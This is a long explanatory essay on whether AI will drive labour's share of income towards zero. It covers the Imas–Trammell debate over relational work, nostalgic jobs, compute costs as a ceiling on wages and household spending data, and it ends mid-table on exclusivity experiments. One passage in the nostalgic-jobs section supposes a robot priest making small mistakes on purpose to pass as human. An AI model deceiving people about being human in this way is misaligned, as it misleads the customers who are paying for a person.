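Evidence from computing on how fast new uses appear is mixed. In *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Patel noted that the number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold while, according to the Stanford economist Chad Jones, the share of the economy spent on computing has shrunk. New uses for computers came too slowly to keep up with supply, as in the version of Trammell's formula where N stays constant. But AI may have changed this. Patel also said that an H100, a chip used for AI, cost more to rent in June 2026 than three years earlier, although better chips had come out since. Imas called the number of new uses people find for computing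 power "the ultimate question".

Much of the money may also go to invention. American spending on research and development has risen from less than 1 per cent of GDP before 1950 to 3.5 per cent today. If AI systems do the research, that spending will go to the owners of capital.

### Rich people who would rather invest

Imas expects competition for status to keep people paying human makers. Trammell thinks it might draw money away from them, because people can also compete by owning things that earn money. Some of the rich buy sports teams, newspapers or famous restaurants, and others want to top the list of the wealthiest. In principle, two people competing to own more machines could push labour's share to zero if building the machines took no labour.

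Patel put a version of this to Imas in the interview. Mark Zuckerberg hires martial arts instructors, but most of his wealth is in Meta shares, and he would rather have the company build data centres than pay him the money to spend. Trammell added that people who never tire of accumulating will save more than others, so in the long run they will own most of the wealth, and the economy will mostly produce what they want. These people need not be greedy, since someone who believes in creating as much happiness as possible might want endless computing power to run happy artificial minds.

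Imas replied that the tycoons of the past generally wanted admiration and ended up building libraries. He also expected the returns on capital to fall as it became plentiful, which would encourage the rich to spend. Trammell agreed that fortunes have tended to break up, but attributed this to heirs who squandered them and foundations that spent them. Either could stop happening if people lived much longer, and Imas accepted that very long lives would change his account as well. He said he had nothing to say about the possibility that a handful of exceptions might be enough.

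The objection could still hold, but only if a few people kept their fortunes growing faster than the economy for generations and no government could tax away enough of the gains to matter.

### The exchange under Imas's essay

Imas ended his April essay by saying that he was asking where spending and jobs would go, while Trammell was asking where labour's share would end up. Trammell replied in the comments that, if so, his question was the one that mattered for labour's share. Imas conceded that he had overstated the difference. Both were asking whether new machine-made goods would outweigh the move into relational work, but they expected different answers.

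Trammell and Imas disagreed first about which jobs to count. Trammell had used spending on performers to measure demand for human work. Imas called performers a "red herring" and said the right category included education, care, hospitality and therapy, which already make up a large part of the economy. Trammell partly accepted this. He wrote that if medicine and coffee shops are partly relational, the relational share may have risen a lot over the centuries even though the performers' share has not.

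So Imas rebutted the claim that relational work has always been negligible. He did not show how much of what people spend on medicine or teaching is for having a human do the work, and we cannot work that out from past spending, because machines could not do the work then.

A broader category also helps Imas's argument less in the long run than it seems to. Suppose human services matter ten times as much as in Trammell's formula, so that they provide up to 10 units of satisfaction instead of 1. Labour's share is then 50 per cent when K and N are both 10, 9 per cent when they are both 100, and 1 per cent when they are both 1,000. The share starts much higher and takes longer to fall, which could matter enormously to several generations of workers. But it still falls towards zero if invention keeps pace with output.

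The other dispute was over whether the spending of today's rich shows what everyone will buy later. Imas had written that billionaires buy handmade clothes and art and eat hand-prepared food. Trammell objected that the rich have spent more than the poor on human work since the Dark Ages, yet society as a whole, now hundreds of times richer, still spends almost nothing on performers. He argued that the budget of someone in medieval England with 40 times the average income would be a poor guide to what an American on $40,000 buys in 2026, because the American can buy things that were not available then.

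Imas answered that medieval buyers were not choosing between handmade goods and cheap automated ones, while today's rich are, and still choose the human version. This is a good reason to trust today's rich more than medieval lords as a guide, but it does not answer Trammell's objection that AI will create goods that even billionaires cannot buy now. Trammell repeated that objection and suggested that the middle class of the future may spend less on human services than today's billionaires do, despite being richer. Imas mostly restated his view, adding that new varieties of goods would probably include relational ones.

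Trammell's argument also has a gap. He wrote that the rich favour artisanal goods only because nobody has yet invented the commodities they would prefer, but he has no direct evidence that this is the only reason. People who can already afford any machine-made product on the market might still want human attention, whatever new products appear.

Imas and Trammell also both cited Joachim Hubmer's data on American households. Imas cited the finding that richer people buy more labour-intensive goods, and Trammell cited the finding that technology still reduced labour's share.

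In June, Imas told Patel that labour's share goes to zero if the variety of machine goods grows fast enough and nothing similar happens in human services. They agree on this mechanism but disagree about how fast new machine goods will arrive and how many new human services will come with them, and neither has an estimate.

### A falling share and a share of zero

The economist Brian Albrecht had already argued, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), that claiming labour's share will fall is very different from claiming it will fall to zero. He was replying to an essay by Trammell and Patel, which forecast that AI would bring about the ever-rising inequality Thomas Piketty had warned of. Albrecht accepts that machines may come to replace workers easily and that capital's share could then rise a long way. But he says it can reach 100 per cent only if machines are perfect substitutes for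 people in everything, or if capital keeps growing without limit relative to labour.

He doubts that capital will keep growing, because investors need a return that compensates them for waiting and for their machines' loss of value. Rapid progress makes machines obsolete sooner. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value a year and investors want another 3 per cent for waiting, each new machine must earn 33 per cent a year, however many there already are. Once returns fall below that, investors stop adding machines. Capital's share might then stop rising at 50 to 70 per cent, leaving labour the rest.

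That range would fit Imas's scenario, in which the relational sector could grow from 30 to 63 per cent of spending while labour's share fell to about 38. But Albrecht's figure of 30 per cent is an illustration, and the rising rent on three-year-old H100 chips shows that better hardware does not always make older hardware lose value so quickly. Albrecht's model also has a single product, so it leaves out the possibility that people tire of old goods or want new ones, which Trammell's March essay considers. In the interview, Trammell added that robots could multiply a hundredfold in a year while their price relative to other goods collapsed, so their owners would not necessarily earn a very high return.

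Nothing in the current data yet supports the forecast that the labour share will fall towards zero. Prakken, a former chief US economist at S&P Global, found that labour's share of American income had not declined more than three and a half years after the launch of ChatGPT, after correcting for the recent surge in customs duties. Both sides would expect this while machines still need people nearly everywhere.

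### Nostalgic jobs

The idea that people might keep jobs simply because they are human is older than this debate. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, called such work "nostalgic jobs", gave priests, judges and lawmakers as examples, and asked whether these jobs could stop labour from becoming redundant. They called labour strongly redundant if machines can do every valuable task for less than it costs to keep a worker alive, and weakly redundant if the market wage falls below that cost even though some jobs still need a human.

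Even if machines could do nostalgic jobs better and more cheaply, labour is not strongly redundant as long as customers insist on a human, because a machine then cannot supply what they are paying for. But labour may still be weakly redundant. Korinek and Juelfs imagine an economy in which somebody must press the "on" switch of the machines every morning. Labour is essential there, but one person can do the job, and everyone else competes for work worth less than a living wage. So it matters how many nostalgic jobs survive, and they name three conditions.

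One condition for a lasting premium on human work is that customers can tell it from a machine's. A robot priest might understand people better than a human priest, and could make small mistakes on purpose to pass as human. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) makes this condition central. Work with a proven human origin could sell at a premium, while anything unverified would sell as a commodity, even if a person had made it. The condition is easy to meet for a massage or a football match and much harder for an illustration or a letter of advice.

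Customers must also go on preferring a human when the machine is as good or better. Korinek and Juelfs doubt that they will where mistakes are serious. They think well-designed artificial judges might be more accurate and more humane than human ones, and that it may come to seem "brutish" to insist on a worse service because a person provides it. Imas offered Patel an evolutionary argument that the preference will last, though not as a prediction. He argued that people who want to deal with other people are more likely to find partners and have children than people content with machines, so natural selection should preserve the preference. Patel pointed out that this depends on how people reproduce in future. Even if Imas is right, a preference for human friends and partners need not extend to judges.

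The remaining condition is that people have enough income to pay for one another's services. Korinek and Juelfs count income from capital as well as wages, so nostalgic jobs could survive a very low labour share if ordinary people owned some of the machines or received part of the income from them. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* predicts that, without this, a falling labour share will shrink the market for human work. The main buyers left would be the rich, who live on capital income and want human work partly for its status, and institutions that need a human to be accountable for legal or ethical reasons.

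## Theory: who would pay for relational work, and what it would earn

Relational jobs could survive in large numbers and still pay poorly. Someone who prefers a human tutor has to be able to afford one, and the tutor's pay depends on how many other people offer lessons. The journalist Jasmine Sun, in *notes on AI, labor, and China*, wrote in May 2026 that most workers may end up as "handmaidens to the super-rich" while making do with cheap digital services. Deming's summary on forklightning presents this as a forecast that relational jobs will pay low wages, but Sun offered it as a possibility and said she had no clue how AI would change work in the very long run.

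Sun had just published an essay in the New York Times on Silicon Valley's fear of a "permanent underclass", people whose labour nobody needs any more. She told the academic Rory Truex, in *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?*, that the phrase was partly a joke and that she was describing the belief without endorsing it. She doubts relational work partly because, when her own therapist doubled the hourly rate, she stopped going and talked more to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot.

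The rich cannot replace many customers like her, because they have the same 24 hours in a day and can use only so many trainers and life coaches. If displaced workers crowd into relational jobs, they will bid down pay. Sun thinks this has already happened in China, where graduates struggle to find office work and weak household spending keeps the service sector small. Some make deliveries for about $14 a day, and others move back in with their parents, who pay them for housework and company. Delivery driving is hardly relational, so China's example is better evidence of how crowding affects pay in general than of what people would pay a therapist.

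### What relational jobs pay now

Pay in the occupations Imas lists already varies widely. In May 2024 the median American worker earned $49,500 a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Registered nurses earned $93,600 and marriage and family therapists $63,780. Home health and personal care aides, who outnumber registered nurses, earned $34,900, and childcare workers earned $32,050.

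Nurses earn nearly three times as much as childcare workers. Training is a likelier explanation than human contact, which matters in all four jobs. Nurses and therapists need a licence and years of study, which limits their numbers, while far more people could qualify as aides. If AI took over the clinical knowledge and left nurses to reassure patients, many more people could do the job, and its pay might fall towards an aide's.

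Baumol's cost disease has also helped the low-paid, because nurseries have had to compete for staff with shops and offices. If AI takes over much of the work in shops and offices, nurseries will face less competition for staff. Nursery wages would then depend much more on how badly parents wanted human carers and how much they could pay.

### When the missing customers are the displaced workers

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, written before his work on the relational sector, Imas considered an extreme case in which most customers have no money, using a parable from the economist Tom Cunningham. On an island, 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts with equipment that belongs to 10 owners. The workers spend all their wages, while each owner consumes ten fish and ten coconuts a day and wants no more. When someone automates fishing, the workers move to the coconut groves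 and may even be better off, because fish is cheaper. Once someone automates the groves too, the workers earn nothing and buy nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 units a day, but the owners want only 200, so most of the machines stand idle.

Imas's basic model turns this into a formula:

output = baseline spending ÷ (1 − fraction of each extra dollar that people spend)

Baseline spending is what people buy regardless of their income. In his example, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20. If workers receive 60 per cent of income, the average is 62 cents, leaving 38 cents unspent. Baseline spending of 38 then gives an output of 38 ÷ 0.38, or 100. Now suppose AI cuts labour's share to 5 per cent and prices by 30 per cent. The average falls to 23.5 cents because most income now goes to owners. Lower prices raise baseline spending only to 40, since people already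 have nearly all they want. Output drops to 40 ÷ 0.765, or about 52.

The result depends heavily on that last assumption. If we keep Imas's other numbers but double baseline spending to 76, output falls only if labour's share drops below about 6 per cent. With baseline spending above 80, output does not fall even if workers earn nothing.

The basic model also leaves out investment, so the money that owners save disappears from the economy. When Imas adds investment, keeping output at 100 would require firms to invest more than half of that output, compared with 15 per cent before. If interest rates cannot fall far enough to encourage that much investment, output drops to about 37.

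Imas thinks a collapse is unlikely. It would happen only if the owners reached a firm limit on what they want and also declined to invest, even with better technology for making things than ever. Patel found it absurd that they wouldn't invest, because people who had AGI would surely build more data centres to run it. Imas also expects governments to step in before the economy shrinks, though he thinks weak demand could slow growth.

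In his later essay, Imas adds that relational goods give the economy a "release valve". An owner who has all the fish he wants may still want a better tailor than his neighbour's, so his spending can keep rising.

The 10 owners would then hire displaced workers. If each owner wants a cook, a tutor, a musician and a nurse, there are 40 jobs for 100 workers, and the other 60 will offer to do the work for less. The release valve could therefore prevent a slump and still leave workers in the position Sun fears. But if all 110 islanders owned the machines together, everyone could pay for lessons or music, and relational workers would have 110 possible customers instead of 10. One reader of Imas's essay objected that it assumes the gains from AI will reach the population, which they thought more likely in Europe than in the United States.

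Imas also describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which crowding lowers relational pay directly. Their economy uses machines and software to produce corn, and it also produces "prayers", which stand for personal services such as therapy, coaching and spiritual guidance. As software becomes longer-lasting, firms need fewer programmers to write new code, so programmers move into prayers and wages fall for everyone who works there. New machines are funded by what young people save from their wages, so lower wages also reduce investment. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8 per cent and then falls to 4.2 per cent below where it started, while wages fall by 25 per cent. With a much higher saving rate, people end up permanently better off. Each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, and Imas thinks governments and pension funds would have time to respond.

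### The cost of computing as a ceiling on pay

Even rich customers may refuse to pay a person more than a machine would cost, and in Restrepo's model this caps wages. Suppose replacing an hour of a carer's work takes 1,000 units of computing power, each of which could produce 4 cents' worth of something else. Then nobody will pay more than $40 for the carer's hour. If so many people want to be carers that the wage settles at $20, using computers would cost $20 an hour more, so people keep doing the work.

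Much of today's work could survive in this way, but it would survive because it pays little. Restrepo expects supplementary work to continue without rising wages. If carers' pay did rise to $40, computers would start to take over some of the work, which would keep pay from rising further.

His figures also show why the ceiling could take a long time to matter. He cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers perform about 10^21, equal to only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. But he also cites an estimate that computing power could eventually reach 10^54. Once it passed 10^30, eight billion brains would account for less than 1 per cent of the total, even at 10^18 operations a second each, and labour's share of income could be no larger than that.

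Restrepo does not predict that workers as a group will become poorer. If some of them moved to a zone without AGI and worked as they did before, they would produce as much as they used to. In a competitive economy, moving them there cannot raise total output, so they must contribute, and earn, at least that much in the AGI economy. This is a good argument about total wages, but some occupations could still lose badly while others gain. It also assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce things. If land and energy are scarce too, the people in the zone would have to compete for them with the AGI economy. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, takes seriously the possibility that workers as a group will become poorer.

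The ceiling also depends on Restrepo's assumption that enough computing power can make up for any missing human touch, which Imas would not accept. Restrepo asks whether you would insist on a human therapist if you could have a tireless AI team that knew you perfectly, and whether you would keep a sick child from a better diagnosis because it lacked the human touch. The second example is more persuasive, because parents want the child to get well and care much less about who makes the diagnosis. But people who want company may not accept any amount of computing power as a replacement, and in that case the ceiling does not apply.

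*The Skill Content of AI* (Wong, 2026) models an economy where some tasks remain human however cheap computing becomes, because AI's training data contain no first-person experience. Cheaper AI then raises the wage for that kind of work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. If AI systems do more and more work that nobody checks, hidden damage builds up, so people have to set the goals, verify the results and accept legal responsibility. Those tasks seem likely to pay more than serving coffee, but they are close to the monitoring work that Imas expects to be temporary.

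### What people are relatively good at

Deming and Noah Smith both accept that AI may one day outperform people at everything. In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith still thinks the great majority of people could have well-paid jobs. Both rely on comparative advantage, which Deming attributes to people's ability to learn about one another from little information.

An AI model needs a huge amount of data to learn a task, but it can then repeat the task millions of times at little cost. This works well for programming, where the same code should run the same way for everyone, but less well for getting to know people. Knowing one patient well does not save a nurse much time with the next. Relationships also keep changing, so what a nurse learned last year may be out of date.

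On forklightning, Deming relies mainly on experiments in which people and AI models watched someone play a game and predicted the player's next choices. The models did slightly better than people when the player fitted a familiar type, such as greedy or cautious. They did much worse when a player consistently did the opposite of what such types do. People's predictions improved as they watched more rounds, but the models' did not. People also expected a player who had been greedy in one game to be greedy in another, while the models did not.

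Deming's argument is about how hard it is to learn, so it could still hold if newer models score higher, but only if learning about individuals stays hard for AI. A reader of the essay asked what would happen once AI could watch everything we do through smart glasses. An assistant that spent all day with someone might soon know more about them than a nurse who visited twice a week.

The argument also requires AI's time to be scarce, a condition Deming credits to Cunningham. He thinks it holds for now, because leading models still need enormous amounts of computing power and AI companies are raising their prices. Restrepo goes further, since in his model computing power stays valuable no matter how much of it there is.

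Comparative advantage explains why people might keep working, but Deming concedes that it doesn't show what they would earn. He takes up pay in the last part of his podcast series, drawing on the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, named after the part whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In some kinds of production, one mistake ruins the whole result, so each step is worth more when the others go well. This strengthens Deming's case that the last step needing a person, such as winning a client's trust and making the sale, becomes more valuable.

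Patel and Trammell pointed out that this can work in the other direction. Once machines are faster and more reliable than people, a human step may spoil the machines' work, and firms will design their production without one. This is a serious problem for people who check software, but less so for people whose clients are paying to deal with a person. Even those clients may not need many such workers.

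In Deming's evidence on managers, a good store manager at one South American retail chain added between $180,000 and $240,000 a year in profit and received a small fraction of it. Deming concludes that the labour market underprices social skills. If firms can underpay for these skills today, AI could make the skills more valuable without making the people who have them much richer.

### What happened to the telephone operators

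James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied what happened to American telephone operators, most of them young women, after machines took their jobs. In the two decades after 1920, AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switching in over half of its network. Because cities switched at different times, Feigenbaum and Gross could compare those that had already switched with those that had not.

Automation destroyed most of the operators' jobs, but it did not reduce employment among the young women who entered the labour market afterwards. Clerical and lower-paid service jobs grew enough to replace the lost ones. But ten years later, the women who were already operators when automation arrived were more likely than similar women elsewhere to be in lower-paying occupations or to have stopped working.

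These results support Imas's belief that an economy can create new work for people, and Sun's worry about what the work will pay. Imas told Patel that a slow "drip" of this kind could be one of the worst outcomes. Politicians act quickly when unemployment jumps by two or three percentage points, as they did during the pandemic, but they may do little for people who slide one at a time into worse jobs. The operators also had the advantage that machines of the time could not do the new clerical jobs. Office workers may now lack that advantage, because AI can already do a good deal of clerical work.

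### Paying the workers or the customers

Ozimek and his colleague Ben Glasner propose a wage subsidy as a remedy for low pay. In EIG's essay, Ozimek admits that AI may leave many people unable to earn the lowest wage they would accept. Suppose a family will pay $15 an hour for someone to keep a grandfather company, and nobody will do it for less than $20. If the government adds $6 an hour, the companion receives $21 and the job exists.

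The subsidy depends on people continuing to want a human for this work, because if nobody would pay anything for the companion, there would be no wage to top up. It could also help workers less if many people applied for each job. The family might then find a companion for $14 plus the subsidy, so part of the government's money would go to the family. In Sun's world of rich employers and poor servants, a subsidy would partly benefit the employers.

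Ozimek also favours redistributing income, because people with more money would eat out more often and hire more trainers. He expects growth from AI to provide the tax revenue and thinks the obstacle is political, not economic. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing out the returns. Imas prefers a sovereign wealth fund, a state investment fund that would pay dividends to every citizen, as Alaska's already does with its oil money. He would forbid people to sell their stakes, because anyone who sold after bad luck or a scam could be left with no income from either work or capital.

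Imas told Patel that he preferred ownership to a government cheque because shareholders have property rights, while people who depend on a cheque are subject to the decisions of whoever is in power. But a fund takes years to build up, and nobody knows which companies it should buy. A negative income tax, which tops up anyone whose income falls below a set level, could start as soon as it became law.

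Unlike a wage subsidy, a dividend would reach people whether or not they had a job, so more of them could afford to hire relational workers such as tutors and carers. Recipients could also afford to turn down the worst jobs, so a rich household that wanted a cook would have to offer more.

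## Household spending: what richer people buy

Imas expects people to spend more of their money on one another's work as they get richer. One way to check this is to look at what rich households buy now. The US Consumer Expenditure Survey, from which Comin and colleagues took their household data, records what households spend, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) sorts those households into fifths by income. Imas cites figures for 2022, when the top fifth spent about 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth. According to the BLS's *Consumer Expenditures* (2026), the top fifth spent an average of $159,512 in 2025 and the bottom fifth $37,935, a ratio of 4.2.

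Incomes differ far more than spending does. The top fifth received $286,188 on average before tax, nearly 16 times the bottom fifth's $18,125. The poorest households spent about twice their income, probably because many are retired or out of work and living on savings. The richest spent only 56 per cent of theirs, even though the survey counts pension contributions as spending. The rest went on taxes and savings, so a large part of a rich household's income does not go to the tutors and chefs Imas describes.

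Rich households are also larger. In the BLS table for California, households in the top fifth average 3.2 people and 2.1 earners, and those in the bottom fifth average 1.7 people and 0.5 earners. If the whole country is similar, people in the top fifth each spend a little over twice as much as people in the bottom fifth.

### Which parts of the budget grow

A household that spends 4.2 times as much as a poorer one on everything divides its budget in the same way. For Imas's argument to hold, the ratio must be higher for relational goods, and he writes that it is much higher for restaurants, entertainment and education.

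Education fits his description well. In 2024 households in the top fifth spent an average of $4,492 on it, according to FRED's *Expenditures*, which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis draws from the same survey. The average for all households was $1,569. The top fifth therefore accounted for about 57 per cent of household spending on education, compared with 39 per cent of all household spending in 2025. Spending on health care is more evenly spread. The second-richest fifth spent an average of $7,247 on it in 2024, according to FRED, 17 per cent more than the average household. Their total spending in 2025 was 13 per cent above the average.

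The table gives a fuller comparison, using averages for 1982 to 2012 from *Supplement to "The Race Between Preferences and Technology"* (2023) by Joachim Hubmer, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania. The first column of figures compares the share of their budget that the richest quarter of households spend on each item with the share that the poorest quarter spend. The labour share is the part of the price that goes to workers as pay.

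| Type of spending | Budget share, richest quarter ÷ poorest | Income elasticity | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arts, entertainment and recreation | 2.7 | 1.97 | 66% |
| Education | 2.4 | 1.43 | 79% |
| Restaurants and hotels | 1.6 | 1.68 | 71% |
| Other services, such as hairdressing and repairs | 1.5 | 1.56 | 74% |
| Finance and insurance | 1.4 | 1.66 | 63% |
| Health care and social assistance | 1.2 | 1.35 | 75% |
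| Housing | 0.8 | 0.46 | 17% |
| Food, clothing and similar goods | 0.6 | 0.44 | 56% |
| Utilities | 0.6 | 0.70 | 43% |

If these differences in budget shares still hold, and hold between fifths as well as quarters, the top fifth spends about eleven times as much as the bottom fifth on arts and entertainment, ten times as much on education, seven on restaurants and hotels, six on other services, five on health care and three on housing. These rough figures support Imas's claim about restaurants, entertainment and education. The case is weaker for health care, where many of his relational jobs are. Finance and insurance has nearly the same income elasticity as restaurants and hotels, so a high elasticity does not prove that buyers want human contact.

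The share of spending that goes to food and housing can also rise for a while as incomes grow. In 2025, average household income rose by 6.4 per cent and prices by 2.6 per cent. Yet *Americans now spend nearly half of their budgets on food and housing* (Hong, 2026) reports that the share spent on these two categories was the biggest in 15 years. Spending on rented homes rose by 10.8 per cent. Restaurant meals, education, entertainment and personal care together made up about 13 per cent of spending, and the entertainment figure includes televisions and pet food. Since richer households spend a smaller share on housing, higher housing costs are a likelier cause of the increase than higher incomes. One year is weak evidence about a decades-long trend, and the Census Bureau collected no survey data in October and November because of the government shutdown.

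### Why labour lost the race anyway

Hubmer calculated how much of each dollar households spend goes to workers anywhere in the supply chain. Suppose a restaurant spends 40 cents of every dollar a diner pays on supplies and 48 cents on wages. If 55 per cent of the money spent on supplies goes to wages, at the suppliers or further up the chain, workers receive another 22 cents, and the labour share of the meal is 70 per cent. Hubmer did this for the whole American economy, using official tables of what each industry buys from the others. Tracing the whole chain avoids the common error of counting only a company's own wages. If a car maker replaces its own cleaners with a contractor's, its wage bill falls, but the car takes the same amount of labour to make.

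Hubmer then matched these labour shares to the household survey. In *The Race Between Preferences and Technology* (2023), he finds that richer households spend a larger share of their money on labour-intensive goods and services. In an earlier version (Hubmer, 2018), the labour share of what households buy is 6 to 8 percentage points higher at the 90th percentile of income than at the 10th.

The pattern remains when Hubmer allows for imports or firms' profit margins, and when he drops any one sector of the economy. He also checked whether education or occupation, rather than income, explains why rich people buy labour-intensive things. Allowing for both weakened the link between income elasticity and labour share by about a fifth.

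But the link almost disappears if we sort spending into just two groups, manufactured goods and services. The two have similar labour shares on average, partly because services include housing, where little of the money goes to workers. So the long shift from goods to services would not by itself raise labour's share. The effect depends on which services people buy, and Hubmer had to divide spending into 140 categories to measure it fully.

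Between 1982 and 2012, changes in what Americans bought raised labour's share of consumer spending by 3.0 percentage points, mostly because people were getting richer. Over the same years, workers' share of the price of individual goods fell, which lowered labour's share of spending by 8.5 points. The net result was a fall of 5.5 points.

Hubmer attributes the fall in labour's share to cheaper machines. The price of equipment and software, relative to consumer prices, fell by about 3 per cent a year until the early 1980s and by about 6 per cent a year after that. He estimates that when machines become 1 per cent cheaper relative to labour, firms use about 1.4 per cent more of them relative to labour, so their spending shifts from wages to machines. He followed 362 goods from 1982 to 2007 and found that labour's share fell most in those whose production used the most equipment. Before the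 1980s, machines replaced labour slowly enough for rising incomes to offset the effect.

Some economists doubt that labour's share has fallen at all. Imas told Patel about work by Atkinson that finds no fall if the accounting rules stay the same. One change in those rules was to count research and artistic works as capital. Hubmer finds that this change explains less than 1 of the roughly 7 points by which capital's share rose, so it cannot account for most of the fall in labour's share.

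Imas and Trammell can both cite Hubmer because he finds two opposing forces. In his essay for Forethought, Trammell also interprets each of the 362 goods as a large, changing group of products in which new, more capital-intensive varieties keep replacing older ones. Hubmer's model keeps the list of goods fixed, and a lower labour share for "cars" could mean either that factories make the same car with fewer workers or that people are buying a different kind of car.

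The relative size of the two effects is a problem for Imas's argument. Over thirty years, rising incomes raised labour's share by about one point a decade, while technology lowered it by nearly three times as much. Imas could reply that buyers of relational services, unlike car buyers, would mind if robots replaced the workers. If so, workers' share of the price should hold up better in relational services than elsewhere. Hubmer did not sort goods by whether buyers care who made them, so his results do not show whether this is true.

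Hubmer found that firms' investment in buildings and equipment did not shift towards labour-intensive goods, and labour's share of that spending fell by 13 percentage points. If Trammell is right that the rich will increasingly invest instead of consuming, less of the economy's spending will go to consumption, where higher incomes have helped labour.

### How big is the relational sector?

Imas writes that education, care, hospitality, therapy and various local services together employ nearly 50 million Americans, or about three in ten workers. He does not list the industries he counted, but the total is close to the number of people who work in American hospitals, clinics, care services, schools, colleges, hotels and restaurants.

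A count of whole industries includes many people whom customers never meet, such as hospital billing clerks, laboratory technicians and restaurant dishwashers. Even those who do meet customers spend much of their time on other things. Imas thinks doctors' and teachers' work is about half relational. If that were true of all 50 million workers, their relational work would equal 25 million jobs, and half is probably too high for a hospital's accounts department or a restaurant kitchen. But the industries he names leave out some workers who may belong in the count, such as the financial advisers he mentioned to Patel.

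Trammell's figure is far smaller. Arts, entertainment and recreation, which include casinos and gyms as well as concerts, make up 1.1 per cent of American GDP. He and Imas now agree that this measure of the demand for human work is too narrow.

Hubmer's figures allow another estimate, based on spending instead of jobs. In the national accounts, health care, education, restaurants and hotels, arts and other services made up about 32 per cent of consumer spending on average between 1982 and 2012. In the household survey, the same five categories made up 18 per cent. Nearly all of the difference is in health care, which was 17.2 per cent of spending in the national accounts and 3.2 per cent in the survey, because the survey figure covers only out-of-pocket payments. Neither total includes government spending on public schools.

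Consumer spending is about two-thirds of American GDP, so 32 per cent of it is about a fifth of the economy. The relational sector might therefore be anywhere from about 1 per cent to about a fifth of the economy, depending on how we define it. The upper figure would be higher if it included public schools, but it also counts all spending on hospital scans and hotel rooms as relational. Employment data cannot narrow the range much, because they classify workers by employer and occupation and do not record what customers were paying for.

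### What spending records leave out

Trammell's main objection is that budgets from a single year compare rich and poor people who can buy the same products, so they cannot be used to predict what people will buy once AI has created new ones. Hubmer's data show how much this can matter. In any given decade, richer households bought more labour-intensive goods than poorer ones. But a household with the same real income bought a less labour-intensive mix in the 2010s than in the 1980s, mainly because firms had changed how they made things. A forecast based on the rich households of 1980 would therefore have overestimated the share of spending that went to labour among the middle class of 2010.

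The data also give some support to Imas's view. Hubmer found that income elasticities were very stable between 1980 and 2015, so the rich kept their taste for labour-intensive things even as personal computers and smartphones arrived. But making those products still took many workers, and making future ones might not.

Labour-intensive products are also not always relational. Warehousing, couriers and the post have a labour share of about 77 per cent, higher than in health care or restaurants, but few people care whether a human sorted their parcel. Even with a restaurant meal, some of the wages go to farm workers and lorry drivers whom the diner never meets.

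Rich people may buy services simply to save time. *Spillovers from high-skill consumption to low-skill labour markets* finds that skilled workers spend more of their budgets on services that replace housework, because they earn more per hour. It estimates that their demand may explain a third of the growth in low-skill service jobs for Americans without a degree in the 1990s. Cleaning and piano lessons both appear in a household budget as spending on labour-intensive services. But a lawyer who hires a cleaner to save time might be just as happy with a robot, and might still prefer a human piano teacher.

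Insurers and governments also control much of the spending on care and education. Of the $6,470 that the average household spent on health in 2025, $4,310 went to insurance and only $1,260 directly to medical services. An insurer might pay for an AI consultation and refuse to pay extra for a nurse, even if most patients would prefer the nurse. Governments make similar choices for public schools. Household budgets do not show how much patients and parents value human contact in these services, or whether insurers and governments would keep paying for it.

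### The prices nobody has measured

Imas told Patel that economics needs a "Manhattan Project for data". He said that economists do not know how strongly demand for most products responds to price, and that nobody properly tracks which jobs are appearing and disappearing. He also complained that O*NET, the US government's database of the tasks in each occupation, is outdated and poor.

For the relational sector, he wants a conjoint analysis, a method in which market researchers ask people to choose between versions of a product with different features and prices, then work out from the choices how much each feature is worth to buyers. For a clinic, one version might have software do everything for $40, and another might have the same software make the diagnosis and a nurse explain it for $60. If half the patients chose the nurse at $60 and only a tenth did at $100, the researchers would learn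 that some people will pay extra for a human and how quickly demand falls as the price rises.

The researchers could repeat this for every task in the visit to separate the relational tasks from the rest. Patients might pay $20 to hear a diagnosis from a person and nothing to have a person fill in the insurance form. This would give a much better estimate of the relational sector's size than counting everyone who works in a hospital.

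Imas's argument also depends on the extra amount people will pay rising faster than their incomes. Suppose a patient on $50,000 would pay $20 for the nurse and a patient on $200,000 would pay $40. Both value human contact, but the richer patient would pay a smaller share of income for it. If most people were like these two, spending on nurses' explanations would grow more slowly than the economy. The study would therefore have to include people with very different incomes and measure how often they would use the service as well as what they would pay.

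As Patel pointed out and Imas agreed, nobody can survey people about products that do not exist yet, so researchers would have to repeat the study as new ones appeared.

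## Experiments: does a human maker raise what people will pay?

Nobody has yet run the study of clinics that Imas wants. Economists and psychologists have instead looked for a human premium by selling people art prints, short stories and computer games. The most useful of these experiments involve real money. A researcher asks someone to name the most they would pay for a print, which economists call their willingness to pay, then draws a price at random. If the price is lower than their figure, they buy the print at that price, and if it is higher, they keep their money. People do best to answer truthfully, because naming too low a figure could make them miss a print at a price they would have accepted, and naming too high a figure could make them overpay.

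People may also pay more for something because others cannot have it, regardless of who made it. In Imas's account, this exclusivity premium partly explains why buyers prefer human work, and the experiments on exclusivity came first.

### Paying more when others cannot buy

Imas and Madarasz (2023), in *Superiority Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, ran four experiments. In the first, people sat in groups of four, six or eight in a university laboratory, and each could spend $15 they had earned on a T-shirt. The laboratory had designed the shirt for its experiments, so nobody knew a normal price for it or could easily buy one elsewhere. In some groups, the experimenter rolled a die to choose who could not bid, excluding one person from each group of four, two from each group of six or three from each group of eight. Those who remained bid a median of $5, compared with $2.50 in groups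 where everyone could bid.

| Experiment | People | For sale | Who could not buy | Bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory sale | 118 | A T-shirt for every successful bidder | Part of the group, by die roll | Median rose from $2.50 to $5 |
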